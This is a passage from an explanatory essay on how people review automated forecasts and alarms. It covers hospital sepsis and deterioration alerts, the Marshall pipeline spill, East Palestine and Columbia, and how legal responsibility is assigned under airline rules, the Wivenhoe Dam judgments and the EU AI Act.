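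When a hospital hides the scores from bedside staff, a nurse who is slightly worried about a patient can't learn that the model's estimate has risen from 2% to 7%, just below the alert threshold. The worry and the score together might have justified a call to the doctor, although neither did alone. But hiding the scores also prevents ward staff from taking a low score as proof that a patient is safe.

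Authority becomes less clear when the reviewer and the decision-maker are different people. The Duke nurse can't order antibiotics, so if the physician disagrees, the nurse has to persuade the physician, try again later or give up. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the nurse has good epistemic access to the score but limited causal power over the treatment. The physician has that power but may give less thought to a case that a nurse has already triaged.

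A rule for disagreements would help. For example, the hospital could require a senior doctor to see the patient within 30 minutes whenever a nurse and a physician disagree about a red card. It could also record those disagreements and their outcomes, which would show whether the physicians were usually right to say no.

Another Duke workflow, for general deterioration, deals with some of these problems. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, if there is a concern, the nurse who receives the page notifies both the physician and the bedside nurse, so the person who knows the patient best also hears about it. The nurse who was paged adds the patient to rounds for the next 24 hours and writes a note whether or not there is a concern. Team leaders compare the number of pages nurses receive with the number of notes they write to learn how much work repeated pages create and how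 often those pages are worth acting on.

Separating review from response is also expensive. At 4.2 posts per hospital, Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals need about 88 full-time rapid-response nurses, in addition to the remote team. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement depends on sharing remote nurses among many hospitals and may not be feasible elsewhere. A small hospital that can't afford a separate night reviewer would have to send overnight alerts to the ward or leave them until morning.

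### Why the effect of review remains unknown

A hospital that introduces one of these programmes gets a model, a reviewer and a new response at once. At Kaiser Permanente, the response included nurses on duty around the clock, standard procedures for rescue and better access to palliative care. AHRQ says the nurses also made rounds of high-risk patients on their own initiative. These nurses might have saved some of those patients without any model.

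Several explanations fit the 16% reduction in deaths equally well. The model may have found patients whom nobody was worried about, while the remote nurses merely passed on its alerts. The remote nurses may have reduced deaths by screening out false alarms, so that ward staff took the remaining calls seriously. Or the extra rapid-response nurses may have improved care wherever they went. If the first explanation is right, a hospital could save money by sending alerts straight to the rapid-response nurse, but if the second is right, doing so would undo the benefit.

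Clinicians saw the scores directly in Kaiser Permanente's pilot hospitals but not in the later ones. The later hospitals also had hourly scores instead of six-hourly ones and a different procedure for responding, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of showing clinicians the scores. Escobar and colleagues left the pilot hospitals out of their main analysis because of these differences. Adding them didn't change the overall result, so the finding doesn't depend on leaving them out, but this doesn't show which arrangement was better.

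The same problem affects the other two programmes. At Duke, the nurse calls to pass on the model's forecast, add their own judgement and give a reminder of the recommended treatment. With TREWS, researchers can tell from a confirmed alert that a clinician has looked and agreed, but that clinician usually also treats the patient. To isolate the effect of review, a hospital would have to vary only the review and keep the model and the response the same.

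### Randomised trials

Randomised trials avoid many of the doubts about Kaiser Permanente's rollout, but their results have been less consistent. In a trial by Kollef and colleagues, a rapid-response team received automatic alerts about some patients and not others. Escobar and colleagues consider this trial more rigorous than their own study but much smaller. The alerts shortened hospital stays but didn't reduce deaths or intensive-care admissions. The arrangement resembled Kaiser Permanente's without the remote nurse, but the hospitals and models differed too much for a comparison to show what the nurse adds.

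*Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of sepsis alerts. In 30 non-randomised studies, alerts were associated with a 31% lower risk of death (relative risk 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.80). In six randomised trials, the reduction was 15% and could have been due to chance (0.85, 0.61 to 1.17). The randomised results are compatible with anything from a large benefit to a modest harm, so they can't confirm or refute the non-randomised findings.

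Zhang and colleagues also combined the randomised and non-randomised studies and got a relative risk of 0.71. That calculation starts from the non-randomised results, so it carries over much of their bias. Zhang and colleagues found larger benefits from machine-learning systems than from simpler rules, but only four of the 36 studies tested machine learning, and only one of those, with 142 patients, was randomised.

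Alerts more reliably speed up treatment. In a Thai trial described by Al-Juhani and colleagues, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving when staff had machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care. In a US trial of 598 emergency patients, the system flagged patients and also alerted a pharmacist. Taj and colleagues report that time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Alerting the pharmacist may help because the pharmacist can prepare the drug while the doctor is still deciding, but the trial did not test this alert separately from the flag.

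The most encouraging recent result comes from CONCERN, a system that Rossetti and colleagues at Columbia University and elsewhere tested in a randomised trial. It analyses what nurses write in patients' records and their pattern of record-keeping, then labels each patient green, yellow or red. In a 2025 summary of the published trial, Peter Liu reports 36% lower mortality and 11% shorter stays.

CONCERN may recover some of the bedside knowledge that a remote reviewer lacks. A worried nurse might check a patient's pulse more often than the schedule requires. The extra entries would give the model information about the nurse's worry before it makes its forecast, even if the nurse never wrote the worry down. The drop in mortality is larger than most earlier trials would suggest, so other hospitals should try to repeat the result before relying on its size.

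Taj and colleagues searched the literature up to 31 May 2026 and found nine studies, six of them randomised. Four of the nine reported fewer deaths, but only one of the four was randomised, and its benefit was concentrated among patients the algorithm rated as high-risk. The review includes no trials published in 2026. The search wasn't exhaustive, since the review omits CONCERN and its only deterioration study is Kaiser Permanente's.

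Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit seems to depend as much on who receives an alert and what they do about it as on how accurate the model is. This is plausible, but they infer it from studies that differ in patients, diseases and models as well as in reviewers. They included only studies that compared an AI system with usual care, a conventional alert or a period before the system arrived. They would therefore have excluded a trial that sent the same AI alert to a remote nurse for some patients and directly to the treating doctor for others.

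## Three accidents in which a machine's warning did not change the decision

A correct warning can reach a reviewer within minutes without changing what anyone does. Investigators documented such failures in an oil spill at Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, a train derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The pipeline and railway systems detect failures already developing, so they don't strictly forecast. But someone still had to interpret the output and get it to a person who could act, as in the hospitals where nurses screen alerts.

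### An oil leak that looked like a gap in the oil

On Sunday 25 July 2010, at 5:58 p.m. Eastern time, Enbridge's Line 6B pipeline burst in a wetland at Marshall. The company's control centre in Edmonton, Canada, didn't find out for more than 17 hours, during which its staff restarted the line twice. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), about 843,000 gallons of oil escaped, and staff had pumped 81% of it into the broken line during the two restarts. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil. By July 2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

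Enbridge's leak model, the Material Balance System, calculates the expected flow and pressure in each section of pipe and compares them with the meter readings. A large enough imbalance sets off a 5-minute, 20-minute or 2-hour alarm. The 5-minute alarm indicates the largest leak.

The model can't easily distinguish a leak from column separation, a pocket of vapour that forms where the pressure in the pipe falls too low, usually on high ground. Oil pumped into the line then fills that pocket instead of coming out at the far end. The model's calculations are unreliable while the vapour is there.

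Controllers ran the pumps and had the authority to stop the line. When the leak model raised an alarm, an analyst interpreted it, but the analyst was outside the controllers' chain of command and could not give them orders. Shift leads supported the controllers, and an on-call supervisor settled questions the shift leads couldn't.

| Time (Eastern) | What the instruments showed | What people did |
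|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 5:58 p.m. | Pressure alarms at Marshall, where the pump station shut down automatically | The controller completed a shutdown that was already planned |
| 6:03 p.m. | A 5-minute leak alarm | By 6:05 the analyst had attributed it to column separation |
| 8:00–8:30 p.m. | Zero pressure at Marshall | The night shift took over |
| Monday, 4:04 a.m. | Leak alarms from 4:12; pressure at Marshall never above 3 psi | The night controller restarted the line and pumped until 5:03 |
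| 7:20 a.m. | Leak alarms from 7:36; pressure never above 4 psi | The night controller restarted it again and pumped until 7:52 |
| 10:16 a.m. | Line shut down | A regional manager saw no need to send anyone to look, and approved another restart |
| 11:17 a.m. | Line shut down | A gas company worker telephoned to report oil in a creek |

Just before the rupture, the pressure at Marshall had reached 486 psi.

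### How "unreliable" became "false"

The first alarm cleared within minutes, and both controllers on duty told investigators that they then stopped worrying. But the model measures an imbalance in flow, so its alarms clear whenever a line shuts down, even if the pipe is leaking. The leak triggers in Enbridge's procedure included a sudden pressure drop together with a station shutdown, and an active leak alarm. Three triggers required staff to stop the line at once and send an emergency notification to the field. The line was already stopping, but staff did not notify the field in Michigan.

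The night controller and one of the night shift leads said nobody had told them about the alarms. Enbridge required staff to pass on certain information at a change of shift but did not require them to write it down.

When the leak alarms returned at 4:12 a.m., a second analyst also blamed column separation. Enbridge's rules required the controller to stop the line if such a problem was not resolved within ten minutes. The company adopted that limit after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when control centre staff attributed the alarms to column separation and faulty instruments and pumped oil into a broken pipe for more than an hour. This time a shift lead used an unapproved draft procedure that started the ten-minute count only after the time needed to refill the line. He estimated that refilling would take about 20 minutes, but the controller pumped for 59 minutes.

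Towards the end, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. Under another Enbridge procedure, staff were to treat a gap of more than 10% as a confirmed leak. The staff stopped the line but kept to their earlier explanation.

At 6:35 a.m. a shift lead telephoned the on-call supervisor, who thought that either there was a leak, or there was column separation and they could make another attempt to start the line. The shift lead asked the analyst whether the alarm was valid. The analyst said it was false, because the software was unreliable during column separation. The supervisor told them to try starting the line again.

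An unreliable alarm is little evidence of either a leak or an intact pipe, and the near-zero pressure at Marshall still needed an explanation. Under their own flowchart, the analysts had to report that the software was showing column separation and was unreliable, and to say that the decision to start the line was the controller's. The flowchart didn't use the words "valid" and "false", but the control centre's procedures led everyone else to expect a verdict.

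Each side could therefore believe that the other had ruled out a leak. The night analyst told investigators that it was the controller's job to examine the pressures. The controller, shift lead and supervisor treated the analyst's answer as settling the question. The controller had the authority to stop the line but deferred to the analyst, who lacked it. The NTSB calls the analyst the team's de facto leader, although nobody had given him that job. He had spent more than 20 years as a controller, while the controller on Line 6B that night had three and a half years' experience.

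### Why the innocent explanation lasted

Column separation was a common cause of alarms across Enbridge's network. The night analyst estimated that it accounted for three of the five calls he received in a typical shift. It was rare on Line 6B, where the control centre had attributed only three alarms to it in the year before the accident, none of them near Marshall. The ground beyond the Marshall pump station is fairly flat, rising by no more than 100 feet before the next station. Staff could have looked up both facts, but neither shift began by checking the line's alarm history or elevation profile.

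The model did have a fault, which made it easier to believe that the alarms had a harmless cause. Valves at another station had closed for an inspection, and the software was still using pressure readings from behind them. The analyst corrected this at about the time the first restart ended. The alarms returned during the second restart, when that fault could no longer explain them.

The failed restarts were evidence against column separation, because pumping should have filled the gap. Suppose staff had put the chance of a leak at 5% before the first restart, and that an hour's pumping restores the pressure in 90% of cases of column separation but never when there is a leak. A failed restart is then ten times as likely with a leak as with column separation, which raises the odds of a leak from 5:95 to 50:95, and the probability from 5% to about 34%. The staff instead concluded that the column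 separation was severe.

Some people had doubts. During the first restart, the controller told a colleague at the receiving terminal in Sarnia that either the line had drained or he had a leak. The Sarnia operator said he raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst, who dismissed it. After the second restart failed, the controller told staff in Sarnia that "something about this feels wrong". He was about to go off duty, and the staff in Sarnia couldn't stop the line either.

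The next controller looked back through the records, saw the pressure drop from the evening before and told his shift lead immediately. This led to the 10:16 call to ask the regional manager whether to have someone walk the line. The manager doubted there was a rupture because "we haven't had any phone calls" and people would have noticed the smell in such good weather.

Residents had noticed the smell. The first had called the county's emergency number at 9:25 the previous evening, and seven more called over the next 14 hours. Firefighters had searched for natural gas and found none, but their instrument was unlikely to detect crude oil from a distance. Dispatchers told later callers that the fire department had already investigated. The lack of calls to Enbridge would have been good evidence against a leak only if residents who smelled oil were likely to call the company. Nobody at the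 control centre telephoned anyone in Marshall to check.

### The hot bearing at East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing failed on the 23rd car of a Norfolk Southern freight train. Thirty-eight cars derailed, 11 of them tank cars carrying hazardous materials. Trackside detectors measure the temperature of each bearing as a train passes, so that the crew can stop before a hot bearing causes a derailment. The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* reports that the crew received no warning until the train reached the detector in East Palestine, when the axle was about to fail. The crew began to brake, but too late to prevent the derailment.

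The NTSB points to the difficulty of measuring the temperature inside a bearing, the company's operating procedures and the distance between detectors. These problems make each other worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a railway warns the crew when a bearing is 180°F hotter than the air, and that its detectors are 20 miles apart. A bearing measures 60 degrees above the air at one detector and 150 at the next, so neither reading triggers a warning. If the bearing keeps heating at the same rate, it passes the limit about 7 miles later, and a train travelling at 40 mph takes another 20 minutes to reach the next detector. If the inside of the bearing is 30 degrees hotter than the detector's reading, it had already reached the limit at the second detector.

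A rule based on the rise of 90 degrees between detectors would have stopped that train 20 miles sooner. It would also stop some trains with sound bearings, so the railway has to weigh those delays against the derailments the rule would prevent.

Remote review offers a compromise, because a railway can have remote staff review readings that are too low to justify warning the crew. Norfolk Southern's Advanced Train Control desk had procedures for how staff used the detectors' information and communicated it to crews. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1813* (2024) concludes that those procedures and the number of staff on duty at the desk may have contributed to the accident.

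Staffing matters because a reviewer has to finish before the train's condition changes. If one person reviews ten alerts at five minutes each, the tenth waits 45 minutes. In the example, the train would reach the next detector in 30 minutes. A lower alert threshold would lengthen the queue and could delay the most urgent warning.

The crew also can't easily tell when a review is late, because if the desk doesn't call, either someone has checked the reading and judged it harmless or nobody has looked at it yet. A railway could set a time limit on each review and automatically instruct the crew to slow down if the review isn't finished by then.

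### Columbia and the Crater model

During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) conducted the official inquiry.

NASA staff knew about the strike during the flight but not how much damage it had done. None of the three remaining camera sites that could have filmed it gave a clear view. One lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus and the third showed only the upper side of the wing. According to the board's account, republished by the news site Spaceflight Now, the group analysing the launch pictures had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. The group decided to ask for ground-based images of the shuttle in orbit, but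 NASA never obtained any that showed the damage.

Engineers therefore had to rely on a model called Crater, which estimates how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles that protect a shuttle from heat. Crater predicted deep damage. The engineers discounted this because they believed the model tended to overstate damage. But they were using it on a much larger piece of debris than its tests had covered.

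Crater's record of overstating damage from small pieces of debris didn't show that it would also overstate damage from a large one. Outside the range of its tests, it could be wrong in either direction. The engineers had good reason to distrust Crater's figure, but not to replace it with a reassuring one. Their uncertainty was a reason to get pictures of the wing. The board found that NASA's tools for assessing debris damage, including Crater, were inadequate, according to findings republished by Spaceflight Now.

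The briefing did not convey the uncertainty to the managers who decided what to do about the strike. If managers hear only that engineers expect no dangerous damage, they can't tell whether that judgement rests on a test of similar debris or on an extrapolation. They may assume that the engineers have checked whether the model applies, while the engineers may assume that the managers know how rough the model is.

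Foam loss was also familiar. The board (CAIB) found photographic evidence of it on 65 of the 79 missions with images. Familiarity can make a hazard seem smaller than the record justifies. If 65 flights had lost foam and all had returned safely, the risk on each such flight could still be almost 5%, by the 3/n rule for zero events in n cases. Those flights would also be weak evidence about the risk from an unusually large piece.

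Crater's warning concerned the tiles, but the foam critically damaged the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge. Engineers who believed the warning would still have had a strong reason to ask for pictures, which might have shown the actual damage.

### What a hand-off has to carry

At Marshall and in the Columbia briefing, people turned a statement about a model's limits into a statement that the danger was small. A reviewer can prevent this by reporting the model's output, what the reviewer has checked and what nobody has checked. An accurate report to the supervisor at 6:35 a.m. might have been: "The leak model can't distinguish a leak from vapour. Pressure at Marshall is close to zero and pumping for an hour hasn't raised it. Nobody has looked at the site." This takes about ten seconds to say and would have made it harder for the supervisor to approve a restart.

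The organisation also has to decide which explanation needs proof. Enbridge's ten-minute rule required staff to stop the line unless they could explain the problem, so the harmless explanation was the one that needed proof. In practice, staff accepted the harmless explanation, column separation, without proof and waited for evidence of a leak. The NTSB found that the company's procedures did not ensure that staff ruled out a leak first. A stricter rule would let a controller restart the line only after someone had checked the site or a specified reading had shown that the pipe was holding pressure.

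Such a rule costs money, but the action threshold from the cost-loss model can be very low. Suppose that sending someone to Marshall and waiting for an answer would have cost Enbridge $500,000, and that restarting into a broken pipe would have caused a $50 million loss. Waiting is then cheaper whenever the chance of a leak exceeds 1%. On these figures, the supervisor should have waited even if he thought a leak was unlikely, unless someone had evidence that put the chance below 1%.

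Formal authority to stop is not enough if the person who has it depends on someone else's judgement. Enbridge's controllers could stop a line without fear of punishment, but few of those involved had experienced a rupture. They practised responding to leaks in annual simulations, but the simulators didn't reproduce the leak model's alarms. Controllers had to requalify every three years, while analysts, shift leads and supervisors did not. The company trained these groups separately. The NTSB recommended that they train as teams twice a year, using the leak model as well as the ordinary pressure displays.

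Joint exercises could include the hand-off itself. An instructor might have the analyst report column separation when the pipe has actually burst, and see whether the controller asks about the pressure. The exercise would also show whether the controller knows what the analyst has left unchecked, which neither can learn by practising alone.

### What hindsight does to this evidence

These accidents are poor evidence of how often review fails, because investigators studied them only after they had ended badly. Enbridge's analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls per shift in 2010, or about 1,200 to 3,100 a year with two shifts a day. If the night analyst was right that column separation caused three fifths of these calls, the explanation that proved wrong at Marshall was correct about 700 to 1,800 times a year. No one investigated those cases, so the report has no count of other alarms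 that looked just as worrying and proved harmless.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, also affects how people read the record. The controller's remark that something felt wrong stands out because the pipe had burst. Controllers may have made similar remarks on many nights when nothing was wrong, and nobody would have had a reason to transcribe them.

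Hindsight also changes the estimated cost of a leak. The 1991 spill released twice as much oil as the one at Marshall, but cleaning it up cost a reported $7.5 million. At that cost, spending $500,000 to check the line was worthwhile only if the chance of a leak was above about 7%. Marshall cost $767 million, which would lower the threshold to below 0.1%. It would be unfair to hold the supervisor to that lower threshold, since nobody knew the cost at the time. But by the earlier calculation, the failure of the first restart could have raised the probability of a leak well above 7%.

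It is fairer to judge people by rules that the organisation wrote before the accident, because those rules do not depend on the outcome. Enbridge staff exceeded both the company's ten-minute limit and its 10% limit on missing oil. But rules can also look clearer in hindsight than they did in use. One controller told investigators that staff had become accustomed to exceeding ten minutes, presumably because it had usually done no harm. The NTSB compares this to how NASA staff gradually came to accept departures from technical requirements in the years before the 1986 Challenger disaster.

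Investigators can reduce the effect of hindsight by comparing an accident with similar cases that ended well. For Marshall, they could take that restart and every other restart from the previous year that lasted more than ten minutes, hide the outcomes, and ask experienced controllers which ones they would have stopped. If the controllers picked out Marshall and few others, the staff had missed a recognisable warning. If they picked out hundreds, or could not distinguish Marshall from the rest, Enbridge would have needed a better source of information about leaks, such as another pressure gauge or a local employee who could check the site.

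## Legal responsibility for reviewed forecasts

After an accident, courts and regulators have to decide who should have acted on a forecast, when they already know how events turned out. They have to distinguish four things that people often call "responsibility". The task of checking means comparing a forecast with other evidence. Authority is the power to act on the forecast or to stop someone else from acting. Accountability is the duty to explain to an organisation or the public what happened. Legal liability is the duty to pay compensation or face a penalty.

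The four fell on different people when Brisbane, Australia, flooded in January 2011 after a large release of water from Wivenhoe Dam. The table is based on the New South Wales Court of Appeal's judgment in *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021).

| | Who had it at Wivenhoe Dam |
|---|---|
| Task of checking | The duty engineers, who ran the flood model and followed the rainfall forecasts |
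| Authority | The senior flood engineer, who set the strategy and worked for a contractor, SunWater |
| Accountability | Seqwater, the public authority that owned the dam and held the only licence to release its water |
| Liability | At the trial, Seqwater (50%), SunWater (30%) and the State of Queensland (20%) |

### How US airlines share the decision to fly

US airline rules give both the dispatcher and the pilot in command the power to stop a flight. The dispatcher plans the flight from the ground, using weather forecasts and other information, and the pilot flies it. Section 121.533 of the federal aviation regulations, *Responsibility for operational control* (Federal Aviation Administration, 2014), makes them jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a domestic flight. AirlineGeeks' *Airline Dispatchers* (2025) describes the same division of duties. Section 121.663 lets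 them sign the release only if both believe the flight will be safe.

A dispatcher must cancel or replan any flight that either the dispatcher or the pilot considers unsafe. For example, if there is a 20% chance of fog at the destination and only one of them wants to wait, the flight waits. After take-off, the dispatcher must still monitor the flight and pass on safety information, but the pilot then has full control of the aircraft, so the dispatcher can't make it divert.

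As with any pair of reviewers who can each override, the airline accepts more needless delays to miss fewer dangers. The rule also makes it harder for either person to assume, as the analyst and the controller did at Marshall, that the other has checked.

Commercial pressure can weaken a veto. According to an FAA advisory circular, US accident investigators recommended telling airlines not to suggest continuing a flight to stay on schedule.

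Neither signature relieves the airline of its responsibility for operational control. The rule for charter and other "supplemental" flights is more explicit. The director of operations shares responsibility with the pilot and may delegate the work of starting, diverting or ending a flight, but remains responsible for it. These rules cover who must make the decision but not who compensates the passengers if it is wrong.

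### The rainfall forecasts at Wivenhoe Dam

Wivenhoe Dam stores drinking water and holds back floods. Releasing water early makes room for more rain, but it can submerge rural bridges and reduce the water supply if the rain doesn't come. Waiting keeps the bridges open but may force a much larger release later.

Under Seqwater's flood manual, the engineers' main aim depended on the predicted water level. Up to 68.5 metres, it was to keep the bridges open. From there to 74 metres, it was to protect the city. Above 74 metres, it was to protect the dam, because at 75.7 metres the water would start to wash away a section called a fuse plug.

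The engineers had one-day and four-day rainfall forecasts from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, which gave ranges but no probabilities. About half the river's catchment lies below the dam, so the location of the rain mattered as much as the amount. Rain above the dam would fill it, while rain below would fill the river and leave less room for releases. The judgment gives these figures for the critical days:

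| January 2011 | Dam level (metres) | Water flowing in (cubic metres per second) | Water released (cubic metres per second) | Four-day rain forecast (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8th, 11 a.m. | 68.59 | 1,399 | 1,085 | 100–300 |
| 9th, 11 a.m. | 68.54 | 1,646 | 1,332 | 75–300 |
| 10th, 11 a.m. | 71.95 | 8,059 | 2,044 | 75–225 |
| 11th, 10 a.m. | 74.10 | 9,606 | 3,533 | 40–120 |
| 11th, 7 p.m. | 74.97 | 6,876 | 7,464 | not given |

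The water released on the 11th met heavy flows from downstream tributaries, and the river flooded large areas of Brisbane and Ipswich. According to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019), the dam's releases made up 39% to 51% of the river's recorded peak flow at Moggill, just upstream of the city.

### Why the trial judge found negligence

The owner of a flooded sports shop sued the engineers' three employers, but not the engineers themselves, on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. In 2019 the Supreme Court of New South Wales found all three liable.

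The judge began with the manual, which required the engineers to use rainfall forecasts when choosing a strategy and to put the city ahead of the bridges. He found that they had done neither, relying mainly on rain that had already fallen. They had helped to write the manual, so he saw their conduct as a systemic failure to apply it rather than a reasonable mistake made under pressure. He also accepted an expert's simulations of how a competent engineer would have released the water, including one in which the shop stayed dry.

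The judge had to decide which forecast the engineers should have used. He accepted that the one-day forecast was the most accurate but thought it gave too little time to make room in the dam. He found the four-day forecast skilful enough that the engineers had to use it, but he wasn't satisfied that they had to use the eight-day one. A leading meteorologist, Michael Manton, had testified that such forecasts were too unreliable to play a significant part in choosing strategies and water releases, but agreed that the engineers should have taken the one-day and four-day forecasts into account.

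The judge added that a competent engineer should be very reluctant to choose a low rainfall estimate, because underestimating the inflow does more harm than overestimating it. He was right about the harm, but an engineer can allow for it by releasing water at a lower predicted level, without biasing the forecast.

### Why the appeal succeeded

In 2021 the New South Wales Court of Appeal set aside the finding against Seqwater. All three judges agreed that the engineers had to take forecast rain into account, so the reversal doesn't mean reviewers may ignore a forecast. The court disagreed with the trial judge about how the manual worked and how bad a public authority's conduct must be before it is liable.

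The trial judge had read the manual as requiring engineers to predict the water level as if they would release no water. The appeal judges used an example to show the problem with this reading. A dam at 68 metres takes in 500 cubic metres of water a second for four days and releases the same amount, so its level doesn't change. But engineers who ignore the releases must predict that the dam will gain about 172,000 megalitres, and so switch to protecting a city that is in no danger. The expert's simulations used the same assumption. Without it, the evidence didn't show that a competent engineer had to choose the strategies that the trial judge preferred.

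The judges also applied a Queensland law that protects public authorities, under which Seqwater was liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no authority with its functions could properly have considered it reasonable. The trial judge had thought the law didn't apply and had used the ordinary test of reasonable care. The claimants had built their case around that test, so no witness had testified about what conduct other dam operators would have considered that unreasonable.

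The difference mattered most for the morning of 9 January. Terry Malone, a Seqwater duty engineer, had asked the Bureau about its persistent forecasts of heavy rain and had emailed his concerns to colleagues. He conceded in court that increasing the releases was by then the only reasonable decision, and the appeal judges agreed that they should have been increased. But the senior engineer was in charge and had called a meeting for that afternoon, and the judges thought it unrealistic to expect Malone to flood the major bridges on his own initiative.

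Malone had done the checking and understood the danger, but he had little authority to change the strategy. The court treated his limited authority as a reason not to hold his employer liable for his waiting. It said less about whether the strategy was sound, because SunWater, which employed the senior engineer, and the State of Queensland had settled before the appeal. *Seqwater decision to be reviewed for potential High Court appeal* (Neilson, 2021) reports that the two agreed to pay their share of almost A$900 million. The dam's owner, which had been assigned the largest share of liability at trial, was found not liable on appeal.

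The appeal judges were also wary of hindsight. Parts of the city would have flooded even if the dam had released no water, and all of the expert's simulations included large releases on 11 January. For most of 9 January it wasn't clear that the city would flood.

Other organisations, such as private pipeline companies, may not have this kind of protection. Without it, they would normally face the ordinary test of reasonable care, and a court could find them negligent for conduct that would not make a Queensland public authority liable.

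### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act imposes duties before anyone is harmed. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

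Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A hospital would breach this duty if it named a nurse as overseer but gave the nurse no power to dismiss or escalate an alert.

The Act classifies a forecasting system as high-risk based on its intended use or the kind of product it belongs to, not merely because it forecasts a dangerous event.

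| Forecasting system | Do Articles 14 and 26 cover it? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| A safety component in running road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Yes, as critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| A system that prioritises emergency patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| A hospital warning model that is a medical device and needs outside assessment | Yes, as a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
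| A public weather or flood forecast | Not on that basis alone | – |
| Safety equipment under EU railway law | Not directly, because separate rules apply | – |

A model for a dam like Wivenhoe would be a harder case, because the dam both supplies water and controls floods.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. Until those dates, a gas company or hospital may have to provide human review under other laws, but not under Articles 14 and 26.

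Neither article requires a deployer to measure whether its reviewers reduce harm. A hospital could give a trained nurse full authority to dismiss alerts, and the nurse could still dismiss more true alerts than random selection would. The Act also doesn't settle who compensates an injured patient, which depends largely on other liability rules.

### Blame without control

Critics argue that oversight duties can shift blame to people who had little chance of preventing the harm. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the crumple zone that protects a car's driver in a crash, except that the person protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

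Her main cases involve operating machines, not reviewing forecasts. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Early headlines blamed human error. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief quickly suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was switched off.

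Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Her article is about how the public assigns blame, not who is legally liable, though she argues that public opinion can influence the law. A few well-known accidents also can't show how often reviewers are unfairly blamed.

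The Wivenhoe case only partly supports her argument. The trial judge divided the loss among the four engineers mainly by how many shifts each had worked. Malone's share was 37.5% and the senior engineer's was 30%, although the senior engineer set the strategy. Seqwater objected that this gave too little weight to the senior engineer's greater responsibility. But the shares determined only what each employer would pay, and the appeal judges took Malone's limited authority into account.

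Blame can also make review worse. A forecaster who expects to be fired for missing one flood has a reason to issue a warning on the slightest suspicion, but the threat of being fired doesn't make the forecaster better at recognising the model's mistakes.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and finds that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask. Green argues that such policies also make faulty systems look acceptable, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. His subject is government decision-making in general, and some reviewers do oversee algorithms effectively. The hurricane forecasters, for example, improved on models' predictions of rapid intensification.

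*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives examples of reviewers with little real influence. British police officers had the final say on what to do with a suspect but frequently followed the recommendation of a tool that predicted whether suspects would reoffend. An outside advisory group looked at the algorithm that set English school grades in 2020 but had no power to change how the regulator used it.

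### The case for a named reviewer

The opposite danger is that nobody is held responsible for a bad forecast. An organisation can't discipline a model or have it explain to a flooded shopkeeper why nobody opened the dam's gates. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way. She objects to blaming the nearest operator while ignoring the designers and managers.

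Gaube and colleagues argue that for oversight to happen, an organisation must choose particular people, train them and give them a defined place in its structure. If those people are named, a worried colleague knows whom to call before an accident, and investigators can more easily find out afterwards who knew what. The judges in the Wivenhoe case could follow the engineers' decisions almost hour by hour because the engineers had signed situation reports and kept a log.

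Naming a reviewer is useful only if that person has real powers. A dispatcher who can refuse to release a flight can fairly be asked why it left in dangerous weather, but a reviewer who can only click "seen" cannot. According to Sterz and colleagues, the same is true of a reviewer who lacked the information or the capacity to act. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) disputes the assumption that human review of a system's output is enough to preserve accountability.

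The airline rules offer a way to keep a named reviewer without making that person take the blame for failures of the wider system. The dispatcher and the pilot answer for their own judgement, and the airline answers for the arrangement as a whole. A hospital that applied the same approach would ask a nurse why they dismissed an alert, and would ask the managers why the nurse had 114 alerts to review in one shift.

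### Requiring proof that review works

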